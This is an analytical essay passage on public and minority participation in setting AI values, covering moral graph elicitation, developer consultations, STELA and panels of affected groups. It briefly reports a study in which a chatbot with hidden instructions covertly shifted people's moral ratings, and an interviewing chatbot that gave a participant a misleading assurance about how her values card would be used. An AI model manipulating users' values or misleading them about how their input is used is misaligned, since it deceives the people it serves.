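The researchers recruited the panel through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched it to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and contained only one small cycle, a set of arrows that leads back to the value where it started.

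Participants showed little open disagreement, even about abortion. In its first report, the institute counted 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, and dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Three-quarters of participants said they had gained respect for the others. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two panels of 300 on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had used Pol.is in 2023 to gather principles for its own chatbot. Participants in the moral graph trial rated their process more highly than the Pol.is panels rated theirs.

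The best-known result is that 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it next to one that other people had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 89 per cent as the share of people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all three inventors of the method helped to write, reports that 89 per cent found both the process and its output fair. These are different claims, because a person can accept that a process was fair and still think its result was wrong.

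The institute warned that participants had judged only the process. None had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and the institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. The researchers also did not ask whether participants thought the right people had been consulted, an important question when a norm burdens a small group.

Participants also saw a mixture of values and chose those that would be wise for their own question. They chose values written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time, and values written for the other two questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. Since the questions ranged from abortion to the weapons of rioters, it could also mean that many cards are too general to offer much guidance in any particular situation.

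### Whether a small group's insight can rise

In a footnote to its earlier post, the institute predicted that other people would often recognise a minority's values as wiser, because minorities know things about the situations that involve them. It mentioned doctors with an exceptional bedside manner, and people who have no bank account or health insurance.

To test this, Klingefjord and colleagues searched the interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. They found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of these conversations. As the researchers added votes to the graph, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

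This is the trial's best evidence that a general panel can record what some of its members have learned from experience. It also suggests that PageRank does this better than a simple count. But it concerns only one value, so it hardly supports the abstract's claim that the process "often" brings such values to the top.

Twenty-two per cent of 60 is 13 people, and the other 47 expressed different values. One participant told the chatbot that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since come to see abortion as murder, and her card was called "Religious Adherence". She was presumably one of the 60, so the people with relevant experience had not all learned the same thing from it.

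Informed Autonomy may also have risen for reasons unrelated to experience. Respect for a patient's informed choice is a familiar principle in medicine, and many participants who had never considered an abortion would already have agreed with it. A better test would be to find a value that people with the experience express much more often than others do, and see whether it rises.

The group was also large, at 60 people, or 12 per cent of the panel. Many norms do their worst harm to much smaller groups. If a group makes up a share q of the population and recruitment is random, the chance that a panel of n people includes none of its members is (1 − q)ⁿ. A group of one in a thousand people, which would have roughly 340,000 members in the United States, has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of having no members on a panel of 500.

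A member who gets onto the panel still has to express the insight. If 22 per cent of members would do so, as in the abortion example, the chance that nobody on the panel expresses it is (1 − 0.22q)⁵⁰⁰.

| Group's share of the population | Members expected in a panel of 500 | Chance that the panel includes none | Chance that nobody expresses the insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
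| 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% | 90% |

Matching the panel on age, sex and politics does not help if the group is spread evenly across all three, but recruiting more people does. About 3,000 participants would give a 95 per cent chance of including somebody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. It would take about 14,000 to give the same chance that somebody expresses the insight.

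A larger panel does not help the group when people vote on the arrows, though, because its share of the voters stays the same. In the trial, 500 people judged three stories each, so there were at most 1,500 votes, or an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows. Suppose that nine randomly chosen people judge an arrow, and that a group is 10 per cent of the population. The chance that its members are a majority of the nine is

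Σ C(9, k) 0.1ᵏ 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 9,

which is about 0.09 per cent. The program in fact showed people stories related to their own values, so members of a group may have been overrepresented among the voters on arrows that concerned them. But even if they had been 30 per cent of those voters, they would have formed a majority of nine only about one time in ten.

An insight from a small group can therefore rise only if outsiders recognise it, which they sometimes do. Once others have worked out the concept of sexual harassment, for example, a bus passenger can recognise it without having suffered it. But most white Americans in 1964 thought that civil rights protest had been mostly violent and had hurt the protesters' cause, and a story about someone who learned to value such protest would have needed their votes. A general panel is more likely to recognise an insight that its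 members have merely overlooked than one that threatens something they benefit from.

### The influence of the machine

GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each move between values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a weakness of the method and say nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway voters. The institute had also worried that the interviewing chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people cards that did not express their true position.

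Later research makes these worries more serious. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot posing as a neutral ethics coach discussed an immoral event with someone for five minutes. It had hidden instructions to raise the person's rating of the event if their first rating was low and lower it if it was high. The ratings changed, and the changes lasted. The study shows that a conversation that short can change people's values, but not that the interviewer in the moral graph trial did so, since it had no instruction to persuade anyone.

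Researchers could check the stories fairly simply by having GPT-4 write two equally persuasive stories for every pair of values, one in each direction, and showing each story to half the voters. If most people approve whichever move they read about, the arrow reflects the writing and not their judgement of the values.

### Turning political claims into personal values

Participants often began the interview with a political or religious statement. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and give "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is Murder" as examples. When a participant makes such a statement, the chatbot asks her about important choices in her life and what she paid attention to when she made them. It writes the card from her answers and does not record the original statement as a value.

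People pick up slogans from their party without thinking much about them, and an organised campaign could easily fill a survey with slogans. People would find it harder to invent a value they have never lived by, because they would not know what to pay attention to. Edelman and colleagues also note that "Abolish the Police" may express loyalty or stand for a considered view about public money and safety, and that readers cannot tell which from the words alone.

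Slogans can also hide agreement. A participant who opposes abortion may want the girl to talk to someone with more experience of life, while one who supports abortion rights may want her to make up her own mind. A chatbot can help her do both. Participants whose first answers looked most ideological were about as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about, so the conversion did not seem to leave them feeling misrepresented.

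The conversion therefore makes sense for the question the panel was answering, which was how a chatbot should talk to a girl facing a difficult decision. She had not asked what the law on abortion should be.

It is much less suited to finding out whether a norm is wrong. "Defund the Police" is a demand that a city spend its money differently. Suppose the interview turns it into a card about looking after one's neighbours in a crisis. The card may describe the participant accurately, but it doesn't mention the police, and a reader of the graph couldn't tell that anybody had complained about them.

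By the same definition, "end the slave trade" was an ideological statement. An interviewer who asked Ottobah Cugoano what he attended to in his own life might have recorded a card about compassion or the equality of souls, which many slaveholders would have endorsed. Anderson's account of the American debate shows that people can agree about values at this level for generations while slavery continues, so such agreement in a panel is weak evidence that the panel's society has got its norms right.

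The institute says that its interview can get beneath a "bad value" such as white supremacy to a motive that others can relate to, such as "protecting my community". A Black family living near the white supremacist might give the same answer, meaning protection from him. Both would then endorse the same card, and the graph would show them agreeing even though he is a threat to the family.

The institute can rightly reply that nobody should train a chatbot on white supremacy. The conversion removes vicious demands as well as just ones. That may suit someone building a chatbot, but someone who wants to tell the two apart needs to see the demands.

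The card called "Religious Adherence" also omits a claim of this kind. The participant behind it had begun by saying that the baby feels pain and has a soul, which was a claim on behalf of a being she thought the abortion would harm. The card is instead about the believer, and says that ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs.

She did object, but for a different reason. She did not want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faith. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide how it responded to all users, and she accepted the card for "fellow Christians" only. This assurance was misleading, because the project aimed to find values for a model that everybody would use.

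It is hard to tell which value lies behind someone's words, even without a chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. When two people independently sorted a sample of the answers by value, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents asked for, and the 49 per cent who did meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

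These findings support Klingefjord and colleagues' view that a single word such as "honesty" is too vague to guide a chatbot. A values card is more informative, and the participant can check it, whereas people in the other study could not check their categories. But she can check only whether the card is true of her, and she may not notice what it has left out.

### Conflicts between groups

The institute acknowledges that some questions fall outside its method. Democracy is sometimes a search for an answer that suits everyone and sometimes a way of deciding who wins and who loses. The institute's process is for the first kind, and the institute says it should resist misuse by "the powerful against the powerless, the numerous against minorities". Klingefjord and colleagues also write in their paper that some questions are fundamentally about power and may have no value that balances both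 sides.

The researchers expect such conflicts to show up as cycles. If one group says that A is wiser than B and its opponents say the reverse, the arrows will run in a circle. The researchers would then ignore those arrows and either leave the question to another procedure, such as voting, or train separate models for different people.

This ought to work when the groups are about the same size. But if nine-tenths of a population benefit from a norm, one-tenth are harmed by it, and everyone votes for the value that suits their own side, there is a 77 per cent chance that at most one of nine randomly chosen voters belongs to the smaller group. The vote would usually be nine to none or eight to one, which gives a clear arrow and no cycle. The warning sign is therefore likely to be missing when a majority uses the process against a minority, which is the situation the institute worries about.

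Where the sides are evenly matched, the researchers drop the arrow, so the graph contains no recommendation. This is honest, but its effects are not neutral. In a town where half the people are tenants who must wait for muddy water, the graph would contain no arrow about the well, and the tenants would go on waiting.

Most changes that people usually call moral progress involved a conflict of this kind. Slaveholders lost their slaves, and white Southerners lost control of the schools. The method may be better suited to harms that nobody has much interest in preserving. Parents and surgeons gained nothing from a baby's pain during an operation. A panel in 1985 might well have judged that a doctor who learned to attend to signs of pain had become wiser, but only if somebody had told it about the practice.

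### What came after the trial

In October 2023 the institute planned to expand from three questions to a hundred, recruit participants around the world and train a version of ChatGPT on the result. According to the 2024 paper, its authors were already training a model on a new and larger graph. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, promised a freely available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The project would train the model on synthetic data, generated by a machine according to the theory, and hire people to evaluate the model. The project's final report gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

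By June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was writing about a different idea, "market intermediaries" for an economy run largely by AI. The intermediaries would bargain with companies on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay each company according to how much it had improved people's lives.

Edelman and colleagues returned to the moral graph at the end of 2025, arguing that a list of preferences makes the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste, and that a model of values should also record the reasons why that change was progress. This is a good answer to part of the worry about random drift, since a society that can give reasons for a change is in a better position than one that can only report it. But a moral graph contains only the reasons its voters accept, and in 1780 most voters would have accepted poor reasons.

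Their evidence that the method works is still the 2023 trial. They describe structured models of value in general as "still mostly theoretical", and leave open whether moral graph elicitation can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. They also suggest that moral graphs could guide AI systems that act as democratic representatives. These systems would work out what people want in new situations without polling them each time. Any group left out of the original panel would then be left out of every later decision too.

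A newer model than GPT-4 could probably conduct a better interview and write a more accurate card, but it would not change how often members of a small group get onto a panel or how often the group wins a vote.

AI companies have meanwhile consulted the public in simpler ways. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on another exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

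An average like this can hide a small group's disagreement. If everyone else agreed with the Spec 80 per cent of the time and a group of 2 per cent never agreed with it, the overall figure would be 78.4 per cent. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were "shared across the crowd" and left disagreement among the participants for later research. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in such consultations.

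Anthropic has relied on large numbers of interviews. It built a tool that lets its chatbot, Claude, conduct them, and first tried it on 1,250 professionals. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the tool interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the exact number as 80,508 people in seven days. They could say in their own words what they hoped for and feared, which a questionnaire rarely allows. But all of them had chosen to use Claude. Someone harmed by other people's use of AI, such as a translator who had lost her clients, would have been included only if she also used Claude.

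To reach people who do not use AI, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans online through the polling company YouGov. Sixty-four per cent were worried that AI would take people's jobs, and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Respondents trusted every other institution in the survey more, which shows that a general sample can record results unfavourable to the survey's sponsor.

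A random sample of that size would include about 52 people from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. This is enough to estimate their views to within about 14 percentage points, but only if the survey asks a question that identifies them. The respondents also chose their worries from a list of 20 possible harms. If a survey of working women in 1974 had used such a list, sexual harassment would not have been on it, because the women at Cornell did not name it until 1975.

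## Panels that recruit affected people

An organiser who suspects that her list of harms is incomplete can look for people who have suffered the harms she left out. She can use one of four designs or combine them. Oversampling means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would give her. Separate reporting means publishing the group's answers apart from everyone else's. Separate deliberation means having members of the group talk among themselves before they meet the other participants. Giving the group authority means that its decision binds the organiser.

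In the town where tenants wait for muddy water, oversampling would include enough tenants in the survey, and reporting their answers separately would let the council see what they said. If tenants deliberated separately, they could learn that other people's children have had fevers too. Giving tenants authority would prevent the council from hearing their views and then keeping the rule anyway.

### Recruiting more members and showing their answers

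Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a population and 80 per cent of its members object to a norm. A random survey of 1,000 people will include about 100 members, and the margin of error for the share who object will be about 8 percentage points. If the organiser instead recruits 500 members and 500 other people, the margin falls to about 3.5 points.

Oversampling does not make the objection any more visible in the total. If 10 per cent of other people object, and the organiser weights the answers to match the population, the total is

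0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 10 = 17 per cent,

which is what she would have expected without oversampling. If she skips the weighting, 45 per cent of her sample objects, but that figure depends on how many members she chose to recruit. Separate reporting solves this problem by showing the 80 and the 10 side by side.

Developers of AI systems often combine such answers. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, note that evaluators commonly average people's ratings or go by the majority, and that some datasets leave out examples on which raters disagree. Bao and colleagues recommend measuring how much groups agree and reporting each group's preferences.

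The organiser still has to decide which groups to report. If she compares 20 groups with everyone else at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and none really differs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to (assuming the comparisons are independent). If she reports only a few groups, she may choose the wrong ones. For example, pollsters who separated Black from white opinion on interracial marriage could not show what interracial couples thought.

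### What disabled people noticed in a chatbot's stories

A group's answers are also only as informative as the questions it is asked. In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) let disabled people question a chatbot themselves. The 56 participants met in 19 online focus groups, mostly of three people. Each session began with requests such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task". Participants discussed the chatbot's answer and then steered the conversation. Afterwards they assessed exchanges from other groups.

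In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought new legs. Participants recognized these plots from films and news reports in which disabled people wait for rescue or long for a cure. One wheelchair user compared them to strangers in grocery shops pushing his chair out of their way without asking. The chatbot also wrote that a character called Tom couldn't play basketball because he was in a wheelchair, although wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport.

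Participants rarely called the stories offensive. The researchers' survey used standard labels such as "toxic" and "insulting". Participants thought these labels were worth keeping but too extreme for most of what they had read. They suggested 33 other descriptions, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". A company that asked only about toxicity could therefore give a good score to stories that many disabled people find demeaning, even if every rater was disabled.

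The study had no comparison group of non-disabled people. Some of them would surely have found the story about the little girl absurd, but they might have been slower to notice which disabilities the chatbot left out. When nobody specified a disability, it mentioned wheelchairs more than anything else and ignored many of the participants' own disabilities. No single story about a wheelchair user is objectionable for that reason, because the pattern appears only across many stories. People whom the stories leave out have more reason to look for it.

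Participants could also be wrong, or too forgiving. One said wheelchairs are not assistive technology, though the World Health Organization counts them as such. Another was reluctant to criticise the chatbot because "it's AI, you know?" Low expectations like this may have led the groups to criticise the stories less than was warranted.

That chatbot is now several generations old, but researchers have found similar problems in later systems. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which GPT-based CV screening penalised disability-related credentials and image generators kept producing images of wheelchairs. It also describes disabled people as early and intensive users of language models, which blind people use to describe images. A panel that asked only about harm would therefore miss much of what disabled people want from AI.

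Newer models may be able to do some of a panel's work. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people found AI explanations of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, judgmental and lacking in nuance. But in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed equally with annotations by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. A model can evidently learn to recognise a harm that people have already described, but this is much weaker evidence that it could find a harm nobody has yet named.

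### Rules from four under-represented groups

Google DeepMind tried to turn complaints of this kind into rules that a chatbot could follow. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. They held two discussions each with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

Experts on online abuse first listed themes relevant to each group. The researchers then used one chatbot to elicit dubious replies from another on those themes, and chose the borderline cases. Participants rated each reply for appropriateness, discussed it and rated it again. Two of the researchers turned the participants' objections into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

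The researchers compared the result with three sets of rules that developers had written, for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. These are some of the categories, as percentages of each set (a rule could count in more than one):

| Subject of the rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Impartiality | 21.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
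| Humility | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The method probably accounts for part of the difference. The researchers had removed the most toxic replies to spare participants, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against harm. The study also did not include a general sample, so the comparison shows what these developers had neglected but not what a general panel would have missed. Many of the rules, such as the one requiring the chatbot to support its facts with sources, could have come from any group of Americans.

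Some individual comments are better evidence of that. One chatbot said that African Americans are under-represented in technology because socio-economic factors leave them with less access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct, but said it left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". A reader who doesn't know about the schools would think the answer was reasonable and complete.

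A panel of affected people can therefore detect omissions, and patterns too faint to notice in a single example, that a general sample is likely to miss. It can also show disagreement within the group, which a general sample that includes only two or three of the group's members cannot. In STELA, Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", while African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. But each group had only 9 to 12 members, and the groups discussed different replies, so the other groups might also have supported a rule that came from one group.

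Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants had limited control. They did not talk to the chatbot or write the rules, and they did not have to agree on them. But the first discussion with each group included a question about what the themes had missed, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second discussion.

Some later projects involve people at an earlier stage. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process in which members of a community decide for themselves which qualities to judge a model by, and reports trials with two populations. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members worked with experts in the field to create a test for health chatbots. These projects partly answer the objection that organisers choose the questions, but the organisers still choose the community and the technology. People who think a clinic should hire another nurse instead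 of using a chatbot, for example, can't express that view by helping to design the chatbot's test.

### Why a group might meet alone first

In most of these projects, people spoke mainly to others like themselves. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser gave the best-known reason for thinking this matters. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser (1990) criticised the ideal of a single public in which people debate as if they were equals. She argued that when people are unequal, ignoring the inequality tends to favour those with more power, whose way of speaking sets the standard.

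Fraser observed that subordinated groups have repeatedly formed publics of their own, where they develop their own accounts of who they are and what they need. She called these subaltern counterpublics ("subaltern" means of lower rank). Her main example was American feminism, which had its own journals, bookshops and meetings and gave the wider public terms such as "date rape" and "sexual harassment". Members can use a counterpublic both to withdraw and regroup and to prepare to argue with everyone else. Fraser warned that counterpublics are not always virtuous, so a demand can be unjust even if a subordinated group worked it out in private.

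In *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) tested whether an organiser can create something similar. In 2006 more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless broadband network, mainly to help the local economy and government agencies. The researchers organised a consensus conference, a Danish format in which a small panel of lay people questions experts in public and then agrees on recommendations. They recruited only from groups with little access to broadband at home, including people who were elderly, disabled or on low incomes. Twelve people met over three weekends, and 15 similar people who did not attend served as a comparison group.

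Participants learned a lot. Before the conference, none of the 12 could say how the United States ranked among developed countries for broadband subscriptions, but a month afterward nine could. The comparison group hardly changed. Participants also became somewhat more trusting of other people and more confident that they were qualified to take part in local politics.

Critics of separate meetings fear that members will hide their differences or talk one another into extreme positions. Here, most participants saw no important disagreement after the first weekend, but by the end all 12 could name one. One of their two longest debates was about free broadband for poor households. Some feared that people would not value a free service, or that it would be worse than the paid one. The group settled on a "free or discounted" service with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price one.

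The panel also made recommendations on users' privacy and the public's role in overseeing the network, neither of which the organisers' briefing had mentioned. This is good evidence for letting panels add to the agenda, but a mixed panel might have raised the same subjects. Karpowitz and colleagues had no mixed panel for comparison, and they say their study cannot show that separate deliberation works better.

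They also point out that moving to an extreme position is not always a mistake. Americans who called for the abolition of slavery in the early 1800s were extreme by the standards of the time. An organiser who treats every move away from the average as a fault would discard some of the best ideas along with the worst.

Researchers disagree about how much disadvantaged people lose in mixed groups. Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that inequality can persist even when the rules of a discussion treat everyone alike. Siu, of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, finds no evidence that deliberation reproduces inequality when organisers structure it well. In an experiment reported in *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund randomly assigned 207 people to like-minded or mixed groups, but they defined the groups by opinions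 on immigration rather than by shared disadvantage.

Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish groups that share an opinion, a position in relation to an issue, or an identity. An organiser who wants to learn how a norm affects people should generally recruit by position, because she already knows much of what a panel recruited by opinion will say. The women at Cornell, for example, all had to deal with men who had power over their jobs, but they did not need to agree about politics.

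Separate meetings can be combined with mixed ones. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, recommend them as one stage of a process that also includes a more representative sample of the public. Affected people can then develop their case in private, and others can test it.

### When a member should speak for the group

Once a group has met, somebody has to take its views to the wider discussion. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) gave "a contingent 'yes'" to the question of whether that person should be a member of the group. Shared experience matters most for communication when the group mistrusts outsiders or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that they are not yet familiar political issues with known positions. Choosing a member also matters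 where a history of subordination has led people to doubt that members of the group are fit to rule.

In 1993 the US Senate was about to renew a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included a Confederate flag. Few senators had given it any thought, and the first vote went in favour, 52 to 48. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, then explained what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, and the Senate reversed itself, 75 to 25. No party had a policy on the patent, so voters could not have instructed a white senator about it beforehand and could only have elected someone likely to notice the problem.

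People affected by a new technology have often not yet expressed its harms as clear demands, which is a strong argument for including them on a panel that examines it. The argument is weaker when a group's demands are already well known. Disability organisations, for example, have published their views on wheelchair access for decades, so an organiser can start by reading those.

Mansbridge's argument also helps answer the objection that a few recruits end up speaking for everyone. One person can raise a consideration that nobody else has noticed, as Moseley-Braun did, but a few people can't show how common their view is. The 11 African Americans in STELA could tell DeepMind that an answer about technology jobs left something out, but not what proportion of Black Americans would have objected to it.

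Which members of a group take part matters even when a panel is only raising considerations. Mansbridge (2023), in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, notes that the best representative of a group varies with the context. The Silicon Valley panel was meant to represent people without broadband, but seven of its 12 members had broadband at home, and seven had a college degree. The organisers had a reason for requiring some experience of broadband, since people who had never used it could hardly judge its value, so this elite capture could happen without anyone intending it.

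The organisers also turned away anyone whose organisation had taken a public position on the network. They wanted an open discussion, but such a rule excludes people who have already begun to fight over the issue. In 1976, the same rule would have kept the women from Cornell off a panel on sexual harassment.

### Advice and authority

Organisers also largely control who gets invited. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants and interviewed five researchers who had recruited such participants. Researchers usually started the process, and they mostly recruited people who would use the system or label its data. Some projects left out people who were harder to reach or less directly involved, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers. Many projects did not document their recruitment well enough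 to show how they chose participants.

Affected people who are invited to take part seldom decide much. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers tend to consult people after making the main design decisions, and that most projects inform or consult participants without sharing control. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing", in which a company collects data from participants, decides what to do with it, and uses their involvement to make its own decisions look democratic.

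Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive a Scandinavian tradition from the 1970s, in which researchers worked with trade unions on the computers entering workplaces. Those unions could bargain and strike whether or not a researcher invited workers to a workshop, a power that focus groups lack. STELA's participants identified themselves by two letters to protect their privacy. This was reasonable for a discussion of hateful speech, but it made it hard for participants who discovered a common grievance to find one another afterwards.

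Fraser distinguished weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong ones, such as parliaments, which also make decisions. By that standard, all the panels described here are weak. Karpowitz and colleagues think an advisory role may be best for the quality of discussion. If a panel's decisions were binding, interest groups would try to fill it with their supporters, and members who worked with a government for years might come to share its views. These risks are real, but the organiser of an advisory panel can adopt the recommendations that require little of it and ignore those that require more.

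Recent proposals would give communities more power, mostly over their own projects. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, has developed a process, described in *Community Models*, that any group can use to write the rules for an AI model. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) ask governments to judge research proposals by whether communities take part in the work and whether they lead it, and to require regular audits of AI systems' social effects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls for communities to take part throughout a system's development, and warns against treating under-representation as only a shortage of data.

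A disabled people's organisation with its own model could get better stories about disability, but it could not stop an employer from using another model to reject its members' CVs. Stopping the employer would require power over how models are deployed, which audits and community leadership of research do not provide by themselves.

A group can have such power if it controls something the developer needs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech from its community and used them to build its own speech recognition. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. Most people affected by AI systems have nothing comparable to withhold, because developers already have their data or don't need it.

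A law could instead give affected groups a veto, but one group might then block something another relies on. Blind people might want a model to describe every face in a photograph, while people with facial disfigurements might object to how it described theirs. A veto for either group would settle the dispute without weighing the other's interests. A less drastic law would leave the final decision to the developer but let affected groups delay a system's release until the developer had answered their objections in public.

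## Whether a survey can stand in for contention

A legal right to delay a system's release would give affected people leverage like that which strikers get by stopping work. But contention serves several purposes at once, and a survey or panel might serve some of them without that right. Protesters report that a norm harms them, and what they risk shows how badly they want it to end. They put the norm on the public agenda, work out among themselves what is wrong with it, and make people in power answer them. They may also stop the norm from working in the meantime.

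In this section, a survey is any exercise in which an organiser recruits people and asks what they think, from a telephone poll to a panel that meets for several weekends. A better organiser could fix some of a survey's shortcomings, but others are inherent in asking people questions.

### Reporting harm

Surveys can reveal harm well, often better than protest can. A live-in maid may have no colleagues to strike with and only one free afternoon a week, and she could lose her home along with her job. But she can answer an interviewer's call in ten minutes. Surveys can also uncover much harm that nobody has reported to an official. In recent years, people have described about twice as many violent crimes in the US government's annual crime survey as they reported to the police.

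An organiser can even protect people from the interviewer. In one version of a technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Has your employer ever hit you?" Anyone who gets heads says yes, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. No single "yes" gives anybody away, but if h is the share of people whose employers have hit them, the expected share of yes answers is

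y = 1/2 + h/2, so h = 2y − 1.

If 65 per cent of respondents say yes, the estimate is that employers have hit 30 per cent of them. With 1,000 respondents, the coin toss roughly doubles the margin of error, from 3 percentage points to 6, but that loss of precision seems worth accepting so that frightened people can answer safely.

Random samples also do not give extra weight to the loudest people. The size of a crowd depends on how many people object and on how well they are organised. *The Role of Social Movements in Fostering Sounder Public Judgment* (Levine, 2019) cites research by Ziad Munson on American anti-abortion protesters. Many had no strong opinion on abortion when activist networks recruited them, and acquired their views as they took part. The size of a march therefore cannot show how many people at home share the marchers' complaint, as a random sample can.

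Above all, people can answer a survey without risking their lives. The authorities in Jamaica executed more than 300 people after the revolt of 1831. If a government is willing to act on what people tell an interviewer, it would be monstrous to require them to die to prove their grievance.

Surveys miss small groups and harms that nobody has named, but better recruitment and more open questions can reduce both problems. Their limits as a way of reporting harm come mostly from how they are designed.

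### Showing what people will risk

Two people may both tick "strongly object" on a survey when one finds a rule irritating and the other would leave her family to escape it. People who ran away from slavery, by contrast, showed how strongly they objected to it.

Organisers can make participants give something up to register an answer. In quadratic voting, each participant gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. If she uses them all on a single rule, she evidently cares about it more than about anything else on the list. But her neighbour also has 100 credits and may use them all on a trivial annoyance, so the votes do not show which of the two suffers more. Asking how much money each would pay to end the rule does not help much, because a poor person can offer little however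 badly the rule treats her.

A conscientious survey organiser keeps answers secret and pays people for their time. The better she protects them, the less their answers show about what they would endure to be rid of the norm, which she could find out only by putting them in danger. She can ask whether they would go on strike, but people often do not know what they would do until they have to decide.

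All surveys have this limit. It is less serious where researchers can learn how bad a norm is from other evidence, such as medical records or how many workers leave an employer as soon as another starts hiring.

### Setting the agenda

Survey organisers tend to ask about problems they already suspect. They can correct for this by ending with an open question or by letting participants write statements for others to vote on. But someone still has to commission the survey, and people who benefit from a norm have little reason to pay for a survey about it. For example, a Congress that refused to consider antislavery petitions was very unlikely to order a poll on slavery.

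Levine writes that one of the main contributions of social movements is to force people to discuss issues that would otherwise be ignored or suppressed. He quotes Martin Luther King, who said that protesters "merely bring to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive".

This limit is also largely one of design, since a law could require a government to hold an open survey every few years, whatever ministers preferred. But a written complaint is still easier to overlook than people blocking an entrance, because it is one of thousands and an official or a computer program selects which ones go any further.

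### Forming a shared view

A pollster can identify the people who oppose abortion, but Levine points out that the pro-life movement is an organised body with members and resources, and that some of its members do not oppose abortion. Members of movements argue with one another and have created places to do so, such as the Freedom Schools of the civil rights movement and the consciousness-raising circles of feminism. In 1961 civil rights activists met at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee to decide whether to concentrate on registering voters or on mass civil disobedience. Haslanger argues that consciousness raising, under the right conditions, can give people a well-founded criticism of their society and a claim on others, though other legitimate claims may outweigh theirs.

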